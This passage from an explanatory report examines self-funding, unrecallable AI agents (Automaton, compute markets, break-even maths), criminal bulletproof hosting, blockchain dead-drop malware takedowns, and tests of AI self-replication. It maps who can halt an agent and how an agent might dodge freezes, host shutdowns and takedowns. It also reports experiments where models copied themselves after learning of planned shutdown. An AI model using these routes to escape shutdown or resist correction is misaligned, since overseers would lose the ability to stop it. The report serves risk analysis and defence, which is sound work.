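The main motive was distrust of people. One developer said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said that buyers trust an agent's token because the agent holds the private keys, so no human can suddenly sell everything and ruin them. A third asked how anyone could deposit money with an agent that its maker might hijack. Others valued continuity. The creator of a blockchain-based social app said that an agent can keep carrying out a policy as people come and go, without anyone getting up at three in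 the morning to sign a transaction.

The same people had serious worries:

- Agents might set harmful goals for themselves. The developer who trusted agents with keys compared the danger to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database."
- Nobody can punish an agent or hold it responsible. One developer assumed that his own team remained legally responsible for its agent because it controlled whether the agent ran, even though someone else had launched the agent's token.
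- Some agents publish things that break a community's norms and that nobody can delete.
- Agents with wallets and social media accounts can quickly mobilize both people and money.

Several interviewees wanted a way to intervene, such as human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, or a group whose members could jointly freeze an agent. Hu and colleagues see a dilemma, because a kill switch brings back the human control that these agents are meant to eliminate. The interviewees' reasons suggest that the conflict is smaller. Someone who fears that a launcher will run off with the money needs to know that the launcher can't retrieve it, which doesn't require an agent that no one can halt. Whoever can halt the agent could still abuse that power by betting against the agent's token and then stopping it, but sharing the power among several independent people would reduce that risk.

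Most of these agents were easy to stop. A manager at a company that builds decentralized finance services pointed out that the models, and the logic connecting them, do not run on a blockchain, and that the agents interact with people on centralized platforms. A game developer said that most agents collapse when someone cuts off their data feeds or access to outside services. Hu and colleagues report a widely quoted figure of $10 billion for the combined market value of all decentralized agents' tokens in December 2024. *Ode to Tunnel Vision*, a forum post, cites it as evidence of an industry "commercializing rogue AI", but the figure measures what speculators thought the tokens were worth and doesn't show that the agents were hard to stop.

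## Automaton and agents that rent their own machines

Spore.fun's agents paid for their hosting with money from people who bought their tokens. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source template for an agent that is supposed to fund itself by working. The agent has its own cryptocurrency wallet, pays for its server and model, and stops when it can no longer pay. Its independence is supposed to come from paying for these services itself. Unlike Costanza, it doesn't rely on an immutable contract, and it doesn't rely on a secure enclave either.

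*Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) notes that developers already had wallets for agents, a payment standard for machines and the "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent at regular intervals to look for work. Wen combined these parts and required the agent to cover its own costs.

### Pay or stop

According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the documentation from Wen's project, an agent starts by creating an Ethereum wallet and using it to sign up for Conway's services. It then begins following a "genesis prompt" from its launcher. The model repeatedly reads its history and balance, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool and looks at the result. It can run commands on a Linux server, register domains, make blockchain transactions and rewrite most of its own code.

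As its balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. It stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent another server, start a child agent there, and give it some money and its own genesis prompt.

Conway Cloud, the platform that goes with the template, sells servers and access to models for stablecoins, without requiring an account or identification. Agents pay through x402, a standard that Coinbase introduced in 2025. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps. The agent requests something, and the seller's server replies with a price and the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent then signs an authorization to transfer the money, usually in the stablecoin USDC. A company called a *facilitator* submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the transaction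 fee.

Every automaton also gets three laws, which forbid it to harm people, earn money dishonestly or deceive anyone. The first law takes priority over the agent's own survival. The software keeps the agent from editing the laws, and any children the agent creates inherit them. But the laws are only instructions to a model, whereas Costanza's limits are written into a contract's code. Anyone can publish a copy of the template without the laws.

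### Who can cut the agent off

| What the agent needs | Who can cut it off | What the agent could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Conway | Another host, if it has a backup and money elsewhere |
| Model | Conway, or the company behind the model | An open model from another seller |
| Prepaid credits | Conway | Nothing |
| USDC in its wallet | Circle, the issuer | Another currency, if it switched before the freeze |

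Conway has the most direct control. It runs the servers, resells the models and keeps the agents' prepaid credits, so it alone can halt every agent on its platform. The credits are entries in Conway's own accounts and aren't protected by a blockchain. Conway Research describes the servers as ordinary Linux machines, so whoever runs them could probably also copy an agent's private key and take the rest of its money. Creating child agents does not reduce this risk if they run on the same company's servers.

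At launch, Conway offered Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each withdraw their model from all the agents by closing Conway's account. Kimi K2.5 is harder to withdraw because its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights, so other companies can sell access to it.

A launcher who runs an automaton on their own computer, which is the quickest way to start one, can stop it even more simply, by closing the program. If the agent runs on Conway's servers instead, the commands that Conway Research lists for the launcher are for checking its status, reading its logs and giving it money.

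#### Freezing a stablecoin

Circle can add any address to a blocklist in the USDC contract, and the contract then rejects transfers to and from that address. Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC this way at the sanctioned Tornado Cash addresses in August 2022. If an agent's address is frozen, its balance stays visible, but neither the agent nor anyone else can spend it. Tether, the issuer of the largest stablecoin, can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to a different owner, which in effect lets it recover an agent's money without the agent's key.

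An agent can avoid a freeze by moving its money to new addresses or into ether beforehand. But each automaton registers its wallet on the Base blockchain as a public identity so that other agents can find it, and an issuer with a court order could look it up in the same registry.

### The dispute over Automaton

Vitalik Buterin had described a self-expanding cloud service as a benign example of an autonomous agent in 2014, but he objected to Wen's project two days after its launch. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his warning against lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, meaning the gap between an agent's action and the moment a person sees the result and can correct it. He wrote that a longer gap currently produces "slop" instead of useful work, and that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, it raises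 the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity.

Buterin also pointed out that the agents rely on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment*, a PANews article by Nancy (2026). This dependence undermines the claim that the agents are sovereign, but it also makes them less dangerous than his main objection suggests, because those companies can still intervene. His concern about feedback applies more strongly to a version that runs on open models and many hosts.

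*Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Wen, reports his view that it is safer to build such agents where a community can watch than to let them develop behind closed doors. People can inspect the template for flaws, but they learn much less about what each agent does with it. In the interview, Wen was deliberately vague about how agents make money, because a profitable agent has a reason to hide its strategy from competitors. An agent that makes money by fraud would have the same reason to hide its strategy.

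Nader Dabit, a former head of developer relations at the crypto company Eigen Labs, defended Wen, arguing that the industry needs more people who build strange things and let the bad ones fail. Christopher agrees that the experiment is worth running but would prefer a controlled setting. Letting bad agents fail is a reliable safeguard only if the agents that do harm also lose money.

### What became of the agents

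Nancy reports that more than 18,000 agents registered within days of the launch. Speculators also traded CONWAY, a token launched by others, and briefly pushed its valuation above $11 million before it fell sharply. Registrations show how many people tried the template, but not how many agents kept running or earned anything.

Wen told his interviewers that thousands of agents were checking for new versions of the code, and that they used up server credits within minutes each time he added $1,000. He had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. At least some of the agents' machines therefore depended indirectly on a person's credit cards. TBPN Digest does not report how much of this money the agents paid back.

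*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post presented as the work of an agent called Tiphis, describes more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. The agent had $7.61 in credits left. It had started 371 short-lived child agents to do parts of its work, and none were still running. The post recommends several ways to earn money, including technical articles, but gives no figure for what any of them brought in. It ends with a request for tips.

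A similar platform reported its results on Product Hunt, a site where developers present new products. Of its first 23 agents, 13 had died. One built 35 browser games to try to earn money, and another spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week. These figures come from the developer's own sales pitch. A high death rate is more credible there than praise would be, but the deaths were also part of the platform's appeal.

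### Renting from many hosts

An agent that wants to escape dependence on Conway can look for machines on a compute market. Akash uses a reverse auction, much like Costanza's daily one:

1. A customer posts a description of the job on Akash's blockchain, including the software, the hardware it needs and the highest acceptable price.
2. Owners of suitable machines submit bids.
3. The customer accepts a bid and puts money in escrow, a deposit that the blockchain holds.
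4. The machine's owner runs the software and draws payment from the deposit as time passes.
5. The lease ends when either side closes it or the deposit runs out.

io.net's platform does more of the matching itself. Customers choose the type and number of processors and pay in advance for a period, and the platform assembles the machines from its suppliers. Although the hardware belongs to many owners, the company can refuse a customer on its own.

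On either market, a machine's owner can end a job at any time by unplugging the machine. But halting an agent on Akash for good would require every owner who might bid to refuse it, and the agent can describe the same job differently next time. Owners also have no obvious reason to investigate a customer who pays. An agent without an enclave, though, has to trust each new owner with its private key.

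#### What open weights change

Open weights also let the agent change its model supplier, but running a large model itself would be expensive. At $2 an hour each, the 16 processors that DeepSeek-R1 needs would cost $768 a day. Allen and colleagues add that machines on compute markets usually communicate over the public Internet, which slows any job that needs constant traffic between them. The agent would therefore want all 16 processors from one owner.

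It is much cheaper for an agent to buy access to an open model from a company that serves thousands of customers on the same hardware than to run the model itself. The agent then depends on a model company again, but not on any particular one. If one seller bans the agent, another may offer the same model. Anyone trying to stop the agent this way would have to persuade every seller to ban it.

#### A fleet that pays its own rent

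Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built a program that rents servers and copies itself onto them without using a language model. Each server shares freely licensed videos and has a Bitcoin wallet. Every 12 hours, it applies a few fixed rules. If it has less than 30 days of rent left, it buys more. If it can pay for a new copy and still keep about 90 days of funds, it starts one. If it has less than two days left and too little money to renew, it sends what remains to the richest server it has a record of.

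The program is designed for SporeStack, a company that sells servers for bitcoin. Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the unmodified decision-making code against simulated versions of SporeStack and the Bitcoin network. The first server started with €10,000 and had no income. It multiplied to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last of them expired on day 153. A server cost €98 a month, so €10,000 could have kept a single server running for more than eight years. Copying itself protects the program against the loss of any one machine, but it also uses up the money faster.

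In another run, the fleet received a regular income and stayed at roughly 40 to 80 servers for 510 simulated days. The researchers simulated the income too, and set it at ten times the rent because about half of the payments in their test network failed. The experiment shows that a simple program can manage rent and reproduction by itself, but it did not test whether anyone would pay for the program's services.

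Although the fleet needs no human to pay its rent, whoever controls its shared code repository can still halt it or take it back. Every 60 seconds, each server checks the repository and runs any update it finds, without verifying who wrote it. A single update could shut down the whole fleet or have it send all its bitcoin to one address. Dogariu and Pouwelse list this among the risks they accepted and plan to replace this form of control with a vote.

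### Four levels of independence

In late summer 2026 Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the cryptocurrency investment firm Dragonfly, claimed that the infrastructure for self-sustaining rogue agents already exists. He is largely right about the infrastructure, since an agent can hold money, buy servers and model access without showing identification, and deploy copies of itself. Whether it can sustain itself depends on whether someone will pay it enough to cover the cost of those servers and model access.

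Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, separate these abilities into four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money and earn at least what it spends | Its host shuts down the machine |
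| 3. Replication-persistent | Start new copies elsewhere and transfer its keys and memory | Defenders remove copies faster than it makes them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also test and install changes to its own code and strategy | No single organization, if the design works |

At level 3, the outcome depends on whether copying outpaces takedown. Qu and colleagues define persistence as making it practically difficult for any *single* actor to shut the agent down, so even their highest level rules out only a unilateral override.

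Real agents do not reach these levels in order. Automaton can copy itself (level 3) and rewrite its code (level 4), but there is no good evidence that it has reached level 2. Its copies also do not give it the protection of level 3 if they all run on Conway Cloud.

Launchers who want a share of the profit may prefer agents that are not fully independent. If all copies use one shared wallet, the launcher can withdraw the money they need to keep running. An agent could instead keep its own wallet and pay the launcher part of its surplus, much as Gregory Maxwell imagined in 2011. Qu and colleagues expect both arrangements to appear before fully independent agents do, because they suit the people who build the agents.

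#### Breaking even

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue is at least equal to its operating cost over the same period:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(server) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries).

The last term covers the money an agent wastes on failed attempts. The paper cites two figures that allow a rough calculation. One developer reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax put the cost of running its M2.5 model at about $1 an hour.

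The revenue is about $28.60 a day, and running a model around the clock costs $24, which leaves $4.60 for everything else. A basic server might cost well under a dollar a day, so this agent could just break even if its tools and mistakes cost little.

The revenue is doubtful. The agent earned about ten cents per post, so it needed nearly 300 posts a day. The site where Tiphis published allows two articles a day, according to that post. At ten cents each, they would bring in 20 cents. A method that works for a week may also stop working once a platform notices it or others copy it.

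An agent can spend less on the model by running it for only part of the day. Three hours a day would cost $3, which is why Automaton slows down when its balance is low. The agent only has to earn more during its working hours than it spends on the model and on rent for a server that may sit idle most of the time.

Breaking even on average is still not enough, because an agent that runs out of money during a bad month cannot wait for a good one. If its balance goes up and down at random with no average surplus, it will eventually reach zero. With an average surplus of μ dollars a day, daily swings with a standard deviation of σ and savings of *x*, the chance of ever running out is roughly

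exp(−2μ*x* / σ²).

Suppose an agent makes an average of $4 a day, with a standard deviation of $30. If it has $100 in savings, it has about a 41 percent chance of going broke at some point. With $500, the chance is about 1 percent.

### Can agents pay their way?

The market for payments between agents is smaller than it first appears. Ling and colleagues counted almost 137 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44 million. But anyone can produce millions of payments almost for free, because facilitators cover the transaction fees. The researchers traced the money and found that 21 percent of the payments were fictitious, with the money returning to where it started, and another 64 percent stayed within groups of linked accounts.

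They could not determine how much of the rest was real demand. It was at least $188,000, the amount that reached sellers they could identify, and at most $20.3 million, the amount they could not prove was manufactured. Over the 280 days of the study, that is between about $670 and $72,000 a day. If all of it had gone to agents with a model bill of $24 a day, it would have supported about 28 to 3,000 of them, but much of it presumably went to ordinary companies that sell data or computing to agents.

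Most individual sellers earned very little. Of the 811 recipients listed for Base in the main x402 catalog, 624 had ever received a payment, and the median among those 624 had earned $3.96 in total, enough to run MiniMax's model for about four hours. These figures exclude any money agents earn outside x402, the payment system that Automaton was built around.

Trading is another commonly proposed source of income. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined ten prominent projects that advertise AI for investing in cryptocurrency. Only three traded with pooled money, while two used passive strategies and five gave advice or simulated trades. Even where the trades were public, the researchers could not tell whether a program or a person had made them. One development team told them that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

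The study also tracked the finances of 11 projects on the Solana blockchain, only some of which were among those ten. By February 2026, the projects' treasuries were up $34.3 million, while people who had held their tokens had lost $191.7 million overall. An agent can evidently raise money from speculators without being good at trading. Most of the study's data end in November 2025, and models have improved considerably since then, so the study is weak evidence of how well the best current agents trade.

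More recent adoption figures do not settle this. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cites a July 2026 filing in which the brokerage Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 agent trading accounts holding more than $100 million. The paper notes that the figures count opened accounts, not active or profitable ones. The accounts belong to Robinhood's customers, and the company can close them.

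Better models do not automatically earn more. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* compares two charity fundraisers run by the agents of AI Village, a public experiment in which several models work together. They raised about $2,000 the first time and $510 a year later, although the later agents were much more capable. Most of the earlier donations had come from people who enjoyed following the experiment, and fewer people were watching by the second fundraiser.

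A self-funding agent has to compete for ordinary work with agents that companies run. Both can use the same models, so customers have little reason to pay more than the work costs to produce. The independent agent has no staff or shareholders to pay, but it has no reputation, cannot easily sign a contract and may lose its accounts at any time. It has a better chance in niches, or in illegal work that legitimate companies refuse. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent under pressure to earn may drift toward spam or fraud even if whoever launched it never intended that. Hosts that ignore complaints would then be particularly useful to it.

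Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet gives an agent automation, not autonomy. The agent can make payments without a person's approval, but an administrator can still shut down the server it runs on, even if the agent is profitable.

An agent may not need to earn anything if it starts with enough money. The $50,000 that Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal would pay a bill of $24 a day for more than five years. The $114,000 in the wallet of Spore.fun's first agent would last 13 years. About $219,000, invested at 4 percent a year, would cover the bill indefinitely as long as prices and returns held steady. A wealthy person launching an agent, or a brief craze for a token, could provide that much at once. Such an agent could fail at every job it tried and still run until its hosts refused to host it or someone froze its money.

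## Criminal hosting and malware built to survive takedown

Some hosts make their money from customers that other hosts refuse. *U.S. Sanctions Russia’s Aeza Group for aiding crooks with bulletproof hosting* (Paganini, 2025) defines a *bulletproof* host as one that knowingly lets criminals run illegal operations on its machines and helps them stay online when authorities try to shut them down. Other criminals have put their malware's instructions on blockchains, where nobody can delete them. Police and security companies have been fighting both methods for years, and the results are the best available evidence of how an AI agent would fare with the same protection.

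### What a bulletproof host sells

A bulletproof host ignores complaints about its customers' servers, whereas an ordinary host contacts the customer and switches the server off if the complaint is justified. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, customers of bulletproof hosts include ransomware groups, drug sellers and the operators of *infostealers*, programs that collect passwords and other personal data from infected computers.

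Anonymity is a different service from protection against takedown, though some hosts sell both. An anonymous host takes cryptocurrency and doesn't ask for a name, so police who want to find the customer learn little from it. But police who only want the server shut down just need to know which machine it is, and the host can unplug it without knowing who rented it. Anonymity therefore protects whoever launched an agent from punishment but does little to keep the agent running.

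A criminal host may also steal the private key of an agent that runs without an enclave, and an anonymous customer could not realistically sue.

A bulletproof host also depends on larger networks to carry its traffic. In November 2008, two such networks disconnected McColo, a Californian host that many spammers used, after a journalist showed them evidence of what it was hosting. Spam worldwide fell by more than half overnight but returned to its earlier level within about four months, because the spammers had found other hosts.

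### The raid on CyberBunker

CyberBunker rented out servers in a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, in western Germany. Its Dutch founder, Herman-Johan Xennt, bought the site in 2013. The company accepted almost any content except child sexual abuse material and anything connected with terrorism. Its customers included Wall Street Market, then one of the largest online drug markets.

German police investigated for almost five years. On the evening of 26 September 2019, some 650 officers took part in a raid and arrested seven people. The bunker's thick walls protected the machines from burglars and bombs, but police had a search warrant and seized around 400 servers. Every service in the bunker stopped, and the police did not have to identify each customer first or persuade anyone to cooperate.

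The raid also gave the police about two petabytes of customers' data, which they would not have obtained by disconnecting the bunker. An agent on one of those servers would have lost its memory and keys to the police unless it had encrypted them and kept the password elsewhere.

CyberBunker, the hosting company, did not reopen. Customers with a backup could start again at another host, and programs outside the bunker kept running. In 2020, researchers at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the Internet, examined traffic sent to CyberBunker's old addresses and found infected computers still trying to reach control servers that no longer existed.

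In December 2021, a court in Trier convicted all eight defendants of taking part in a criminal organization and sentenced Xennt to five years and nine months in prison. It acquitted them of aiding their customers' crimes because prosecutors could not prove that they knew about the specific offenses. A host that avoids learning what its customers do may escape some criminal charges, but it can still lose its machines.

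### The sanctions on Aeza Group

Aeza Group is based in St. Petersburg, where American and European police cannot raid it. On 1 July 2025, the US Treasury instead sanctioned the company, two Russian subsidiaries, a British company it used to lease Internet addresses to criminals, and four of its leaders. The sanctions blocked any property they had in the United States or in the hands of Americans and barred Americans from doing business with them, but did not shut down any servers in Russia.

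Russian police had already arrested two of Aeza's three owners for hosting BlackSprut, an online drug market. Even a Russian host evidently cannot rely on its government to tolerate everything it hosts. But the arrests did not close the company, because the third owner was managing it in the others' absence, according to the U.S. Treasury.

Aeza began switching to a different network within weeks, in response to the sanctions. Silent Push (2025), a security company that tracks criminal infrastructure, detected the move as it happened. A host can switch without moving any machines, because it only has to announce its Internet addresses through a different network. Companies that block traffic from the sanctioned network then have to find the new one. In November 2025, more than four months after the first sanctions, the Treasury sanctioned a British front company that Aeza had used for the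 move.

The sanctions raised Aeza's costs and gave foreign suppliers a reason to drop it, but its customers could stay online. A stablecoin issuer can also freeze a sanctioned host's wallet, as Circle did with Tornado Cash's addresses. An agent that paid that host in stablecoins would then need another way to pay, or another host.

### Messages that nobody can delete

Malware runs on its victims' computers, so it doesn't need a rented machine, but it does need a way to find its operators' instructions. A fixed address is a weak point because someone else can take it over, as Sekoia did when it bought PlugX's address for $7.

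Some malware operators now put the current address of their control server, or even the malicious code, on a public blockchain. Security researchers call this a *dead drop*, after the hiding places where spies leave messages for one another. If an investigator takes over one control server, the operators post the address of the next. A well-designed dead drop accepts new messages only from whoever holds the right private key, so an outsider cannot take it over.

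#### EtherHiding

Researchers named this technique *EtherHiding* in 2023. One early user was UNC5142, a criminal group that Google's security researchers have tracked since late that year. *New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that UNC5142 breaks into WordPress websites and uses them to deliver infostealers. The group stores part of its malicious code on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain similar to Ethereum.

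*DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025) describes the first case Google had seen of government hackers using the method. A North Korean group, UNC5342, uses it to deliver malware and steal cryptocurrency. The group changed the contents of its smart contract more than 20 times in four months. Each change cost an average of $1.37 in fees, and reading the contract is free.

The operators can replace the code the contract returns, but every earlier version stays in the blockchain's history. Other people can still interrupt the attack before or after the malware reads the contract. A website's owner can remove the code the attackers inserted, and the owner of an infected computer can clean it.

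According to Malpedia, a catalog of malware, UNC5342 reaches the blockchains through centralized services, which can refuse requests for a particular contract, as Infura and Alchemy did with Tornado Cash. Google's researchers asked several of these services to act, but only some did. The attackers can switch to a service that does not act if they can still change the code that makes the request.

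#### GlassWorm

GlassWorm spreads among software developers, whose computers often hold passwords for code that thousands of other people use. It hides in extensions for popular code editors and in shared software packages. When it steals a developer's passwords, its operators use them to insert the worm into that developer's projects. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) counts more than 300 GitHub projects that the operators altered this way.

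The worm became public in October 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it got its instructions through the Solana blockchain and used Google Calendar as a fallback. Stores that offered infected extensions could remove them quickly. Microsoft took one down from its store after Koi's *GlassWorm* (2025) identified it. But removing an extension from a store did not clean the computers of people who had already installed it, and the operators published more infected extensions.

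By 2026 GlassWorm had four ways to receive instructions, and each depended on different people:

| Channel | Who could interfere with it |
|---|---|
| Messages attached to Solana transactions | No single party could delete them |
| Records in BitTorrent's file-sharing network | No central operator, but records disappear unless someone keeps republishing them |
| Titles of events in Google Calendar | Google |
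| Rented servers | The companies that hosted them |

On 26 May 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infected computers, disrupted all four at once. If they had left one working, the operators could have used it to restore the others. CrowdStrike reports that infected machines can no longer receive instructions and now contact a harmless server it runs, which lets companies find infections in their own networks.

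The Solana messages are still on the blockchain. CrowdStrike does not explain how it neutralized that channel or what would stop the operators from posting another message. Its claim that it cut the operators off is credible because it receives the infected machines' traffic, but outsiders cannot judge how permanent this is. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike disrupts Glassworm botnet that preyed on open-source supply chain* describes a more modest result, that the operation slowed the attackers' ability to expand.

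The takedown cut off the existing GlassWorm infections, but the people behind them were still free to start new ones and may have done so quickly. Security Point Break's *GlassWorm is Back as GlassWASM, Hiding in Open VSX Extensions* (2026) reports that barely two weeks later, researchers at the security company Socket found what looked like a new version. It hid its code in a format that ordinary scanners do not inspect well, and it again read its commands from Solana.

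A network of infected machines can also last without a blockchain. Sality, whose machines pass instructions directly to one another, operated for more than two decades. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), the company and its partners isolated Sality's machines from the operator in August 2026. The operator had been able to send malware to more than 15,000 of them.

### CanisterWorm and the Internet Computer

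CanisterWorm depended more heavily on a single dead drop. On 20 March 2026, the security company Aikido noticed that someone was altering many packages on npm, a public library of software that programmers build into their own products. *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise* (Eriksen, 2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group that had compromised the security tool Trivy the day before.

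At first the attackers had to run the copying program themselves, using stolen *tokens*, the secret codes that let a developer publish packages. The program altered 28 packages in less than a minute. About an hour later the attackers released a version that searched each new victim's computer for tokens and used them to spread without the attackers' help. Socket later counted 141 malicious files across more than 66 packages (The Hacker News, 2026).

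The worm is named after the *canister*, a type of smart contract on a blockchain called the Internet Computer. A canister can deliver web content directly, so an infected machine could contact it as if it were an ordinary website. About every 50 minutes, the machine fetched a link from the canister, then downloaded and ran the program at that link. The attackers could change the link whenever they liked. They could also switch the worm off by changing it to a YouTube link, which the machines ignored.

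Over the weekend, the group briefly used the canister to distribute a program designed to erase computers set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido said there was no reliable way to tell whether it had destroyed any data (Krebs on Security, 2026).

#### Who blocked the canister

Several reports at the time suggested the canister would last. Tom's Hardware's *CanisterWorm malware wipes Iranian machines for no apparent reason* called the attack particularly hard to take down, and Krebs on Security wrote on 23 March that such canisters stay reachable as long as their operators pay the fees.

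By then the canister was already unreachable. Wiz's *Trivy Compromised* records that at 21:31 UTC it had become "Unavailable Due to Policy Violation". In Creative Collaboration's *Self-propagating malware poisons open source software and wipes Iran-based machines* (2026), a repost of an Ars Technica article, Eriksen likewise says that the canister went down on Sunday night, 22 March, and that it "wasn't as reliable/untouchable as they expected". The block came about 49 hours after Aikido detected the worm, by which time a machine infected at the start would have contacted the canister nearly 60 times.

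None of these researchers names the party that blocked it. The most likely candidate is the DFINITY Foundation, which develops the Internet Computer. Ordinary web software cannot connect to the blockchain directly and goes through gateways called *boundary nodes*. DFINITY's *Appealing a Violation of the Code of Conduct* explains that DFINITY's team reviews websites on the network against a code of conduct for its gateways, and that people whose canisters have been suspended can appeal. CanisterWorm's infected machines used one of the gateway addresses this code covers, and the wording Wiz quotes sounds like a notice from such a review.

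The alternative is a vote by the network's token holders. Anyone can propose a vote to delete a canister, according to *Nintendo Incident*, a summary of a debate on DFINITY's forum about copyright complaints. But gateway blocks do not seem to need a vote. When someone proposed blacklisting a different canister at the boundary nodes, the Internet Computer Dashboard's *Blacklist canister yj3pl-iaaaa-aaaap-ahpkq-cai (trumptoshi) at the boundry node level* listed the proposal as non-actionable because it did not concern the protocol itself.

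If DFINITY blocked the gateway, the canister may still have existed on the blockchain, and people could have reached it by another route. The infected machines could not have, because the worm contained only one address for it. The attackers could have created a new canister for a fee that *Nintendo Incident* puts at less than three dollars, or two trillion "cycles", the network's unit for computing costs. But they could have sent its address to the infected machines only through programs those machines had already downloaded.

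A gateway can be blocked even when its operator wants to keep it open. In 2025 Spamhaus, which publishes lists of suspicious domains, added the domains that DFINITY's gateways use. DFINITY's *raw.icp0.o and icp0.io listed in Spamhaus DBL* warned that some companies' Internet filters might block connections until the listing was removed. Such a listing affects every application behind the gateway, including harmless ones.

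#### What the block did not stop

CanisterWorm did not need the canister to spread. The later version stole tokens and published new copies on its own, so stopping the spread required npm to remove infected packages and developers to cancel their stolen tokens. Programs that machines had already downloaded from the attackers also kept running. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack*, a government advisory from NCSC Ireland, told organizations to switch to known safe software releases and look for signs of infection.

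Criminals also kept using canisters. Anti-Abuse's *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worm Compromises npm Packages to Harvest Developer Tokens* describes CanisterSprawl, a later worm that used one to receive stolen data. The worm had other destinations for the data, so blocking the canister alone would not have stopped the theft.

### How far each measure reached

| Measure | Time it took | What it stopped | What it left |
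|---|---|---|---|
| CyberBunker raid | Almost five years of investigation, then one evening | Every server in the bunker | Customers' backups and infected computers elsewhere |
| Aeza sanctions | Immediate in law, but Aeza began moving within weeks | Business with Americans, and access to property they held | The servers in Russia |
| GlassWorm takedown | Seven months after the first public reports | Instructions to existing infections | The Solana messages, the malware on victims' machines, and the operators |
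| CanisterWorm block | About 49 hours | Infected machines' access to the canister | Downloaded programs, stolen tokens and probably the canister itself |

The fastest of these measures required the fewest parties. One gateway operator could apparently cut off CanisterWorm, while disrupting GlassWorm required several organizations to act at once. Aeza's host country could have ended the company's business more thoroughly than the US Treasury could, but had little interest in doing so.

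#### Cutting off a program that needs no orders

GlassWorm's operators used a blockchain to keep sole control of their program, whereas the launcher of an unrecallable agent gives up control. The takedowns are therefore less encouraging than they look. Malware that waits for orders does little once defenders cut it off from its operators, but an AI agent that chooses its own actions would keep acting, and its launcher would have lost one way of stopping it.

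A blockchain would be more useful to such an agent as a place to store encrypted backups, as in Ekiden. If police raided its host, the agent would then lose only one machine and whatever it had learned since the last backup. But if they found the key on the seized server, they could read every backup encrypted with it, and the agent could not delete any of them.

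## AI models that copy themselves

After a raid on its host, an agent with a backup still needs someone to restart it on another machine. A model that can copy itself would not need that help, and losing a host would remove only one of its copies. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether AI models can copy themselves. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Anthropic researchers, who wrote in October 2026 that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

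### What a copy has to contain

An agent's instructions, its memory and the program that connects it to tools are usually small files, while the model's weights, or parameters, take up gigabytes or terabytes.

An agent that uses a company's model can replicate by copying only its small files and having each copy send its requests to the same company. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post, contrasts this with copying the model's weights, which is hard for current models partly because the weight files are so large. But Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that if OpenAI shut down the server for such a model, the original and its copy would both stop. A copy is independent of the company only if it has its own weights, which in practice means using an open model unless someone steals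 a company's private weights.

### The first tests

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divided self-replication into parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights, installing them elsewhere, and continuing to run. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. No model could do everything, and the main obstacles included passing identity checks and setting up a copy that would keep running. Agents can now avoid many identity checks by buying servers with cryptocurrency, as Automaton's do.

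Xudong Pan's group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested self-replication from start to finish. In December 2024 it reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) that two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves. The group's larger study, from March 2025, gave each of 32 models ten trials. The researchers told the model to replicate but didn't explain how. It had to transfer its files to a second environment on the same physical server, install any missing software, and start the copy. A trial succeeded only if the copy ran separately and answered messages.

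Eleven of the 32 models copied themselves at least once. The success rate rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer, to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

The researchers also report cases in which a model learned during an unrelated task that someone meant to shut it down, and then copied itself without an explicit instruction. A few cases show that this is possible, but not how often it would happen. According to the study, the main test asked for replication directly, and avoiding shutdown was a separate experiment. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) instead says that the 11 models replicated when given prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed".

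The test measured whether a model could install itself on a machine already available to it, so none of the 11 models had to overcome an owner who objected. An agent that has rented a server is in roughly the same situation.

### Copying onto other people's machines

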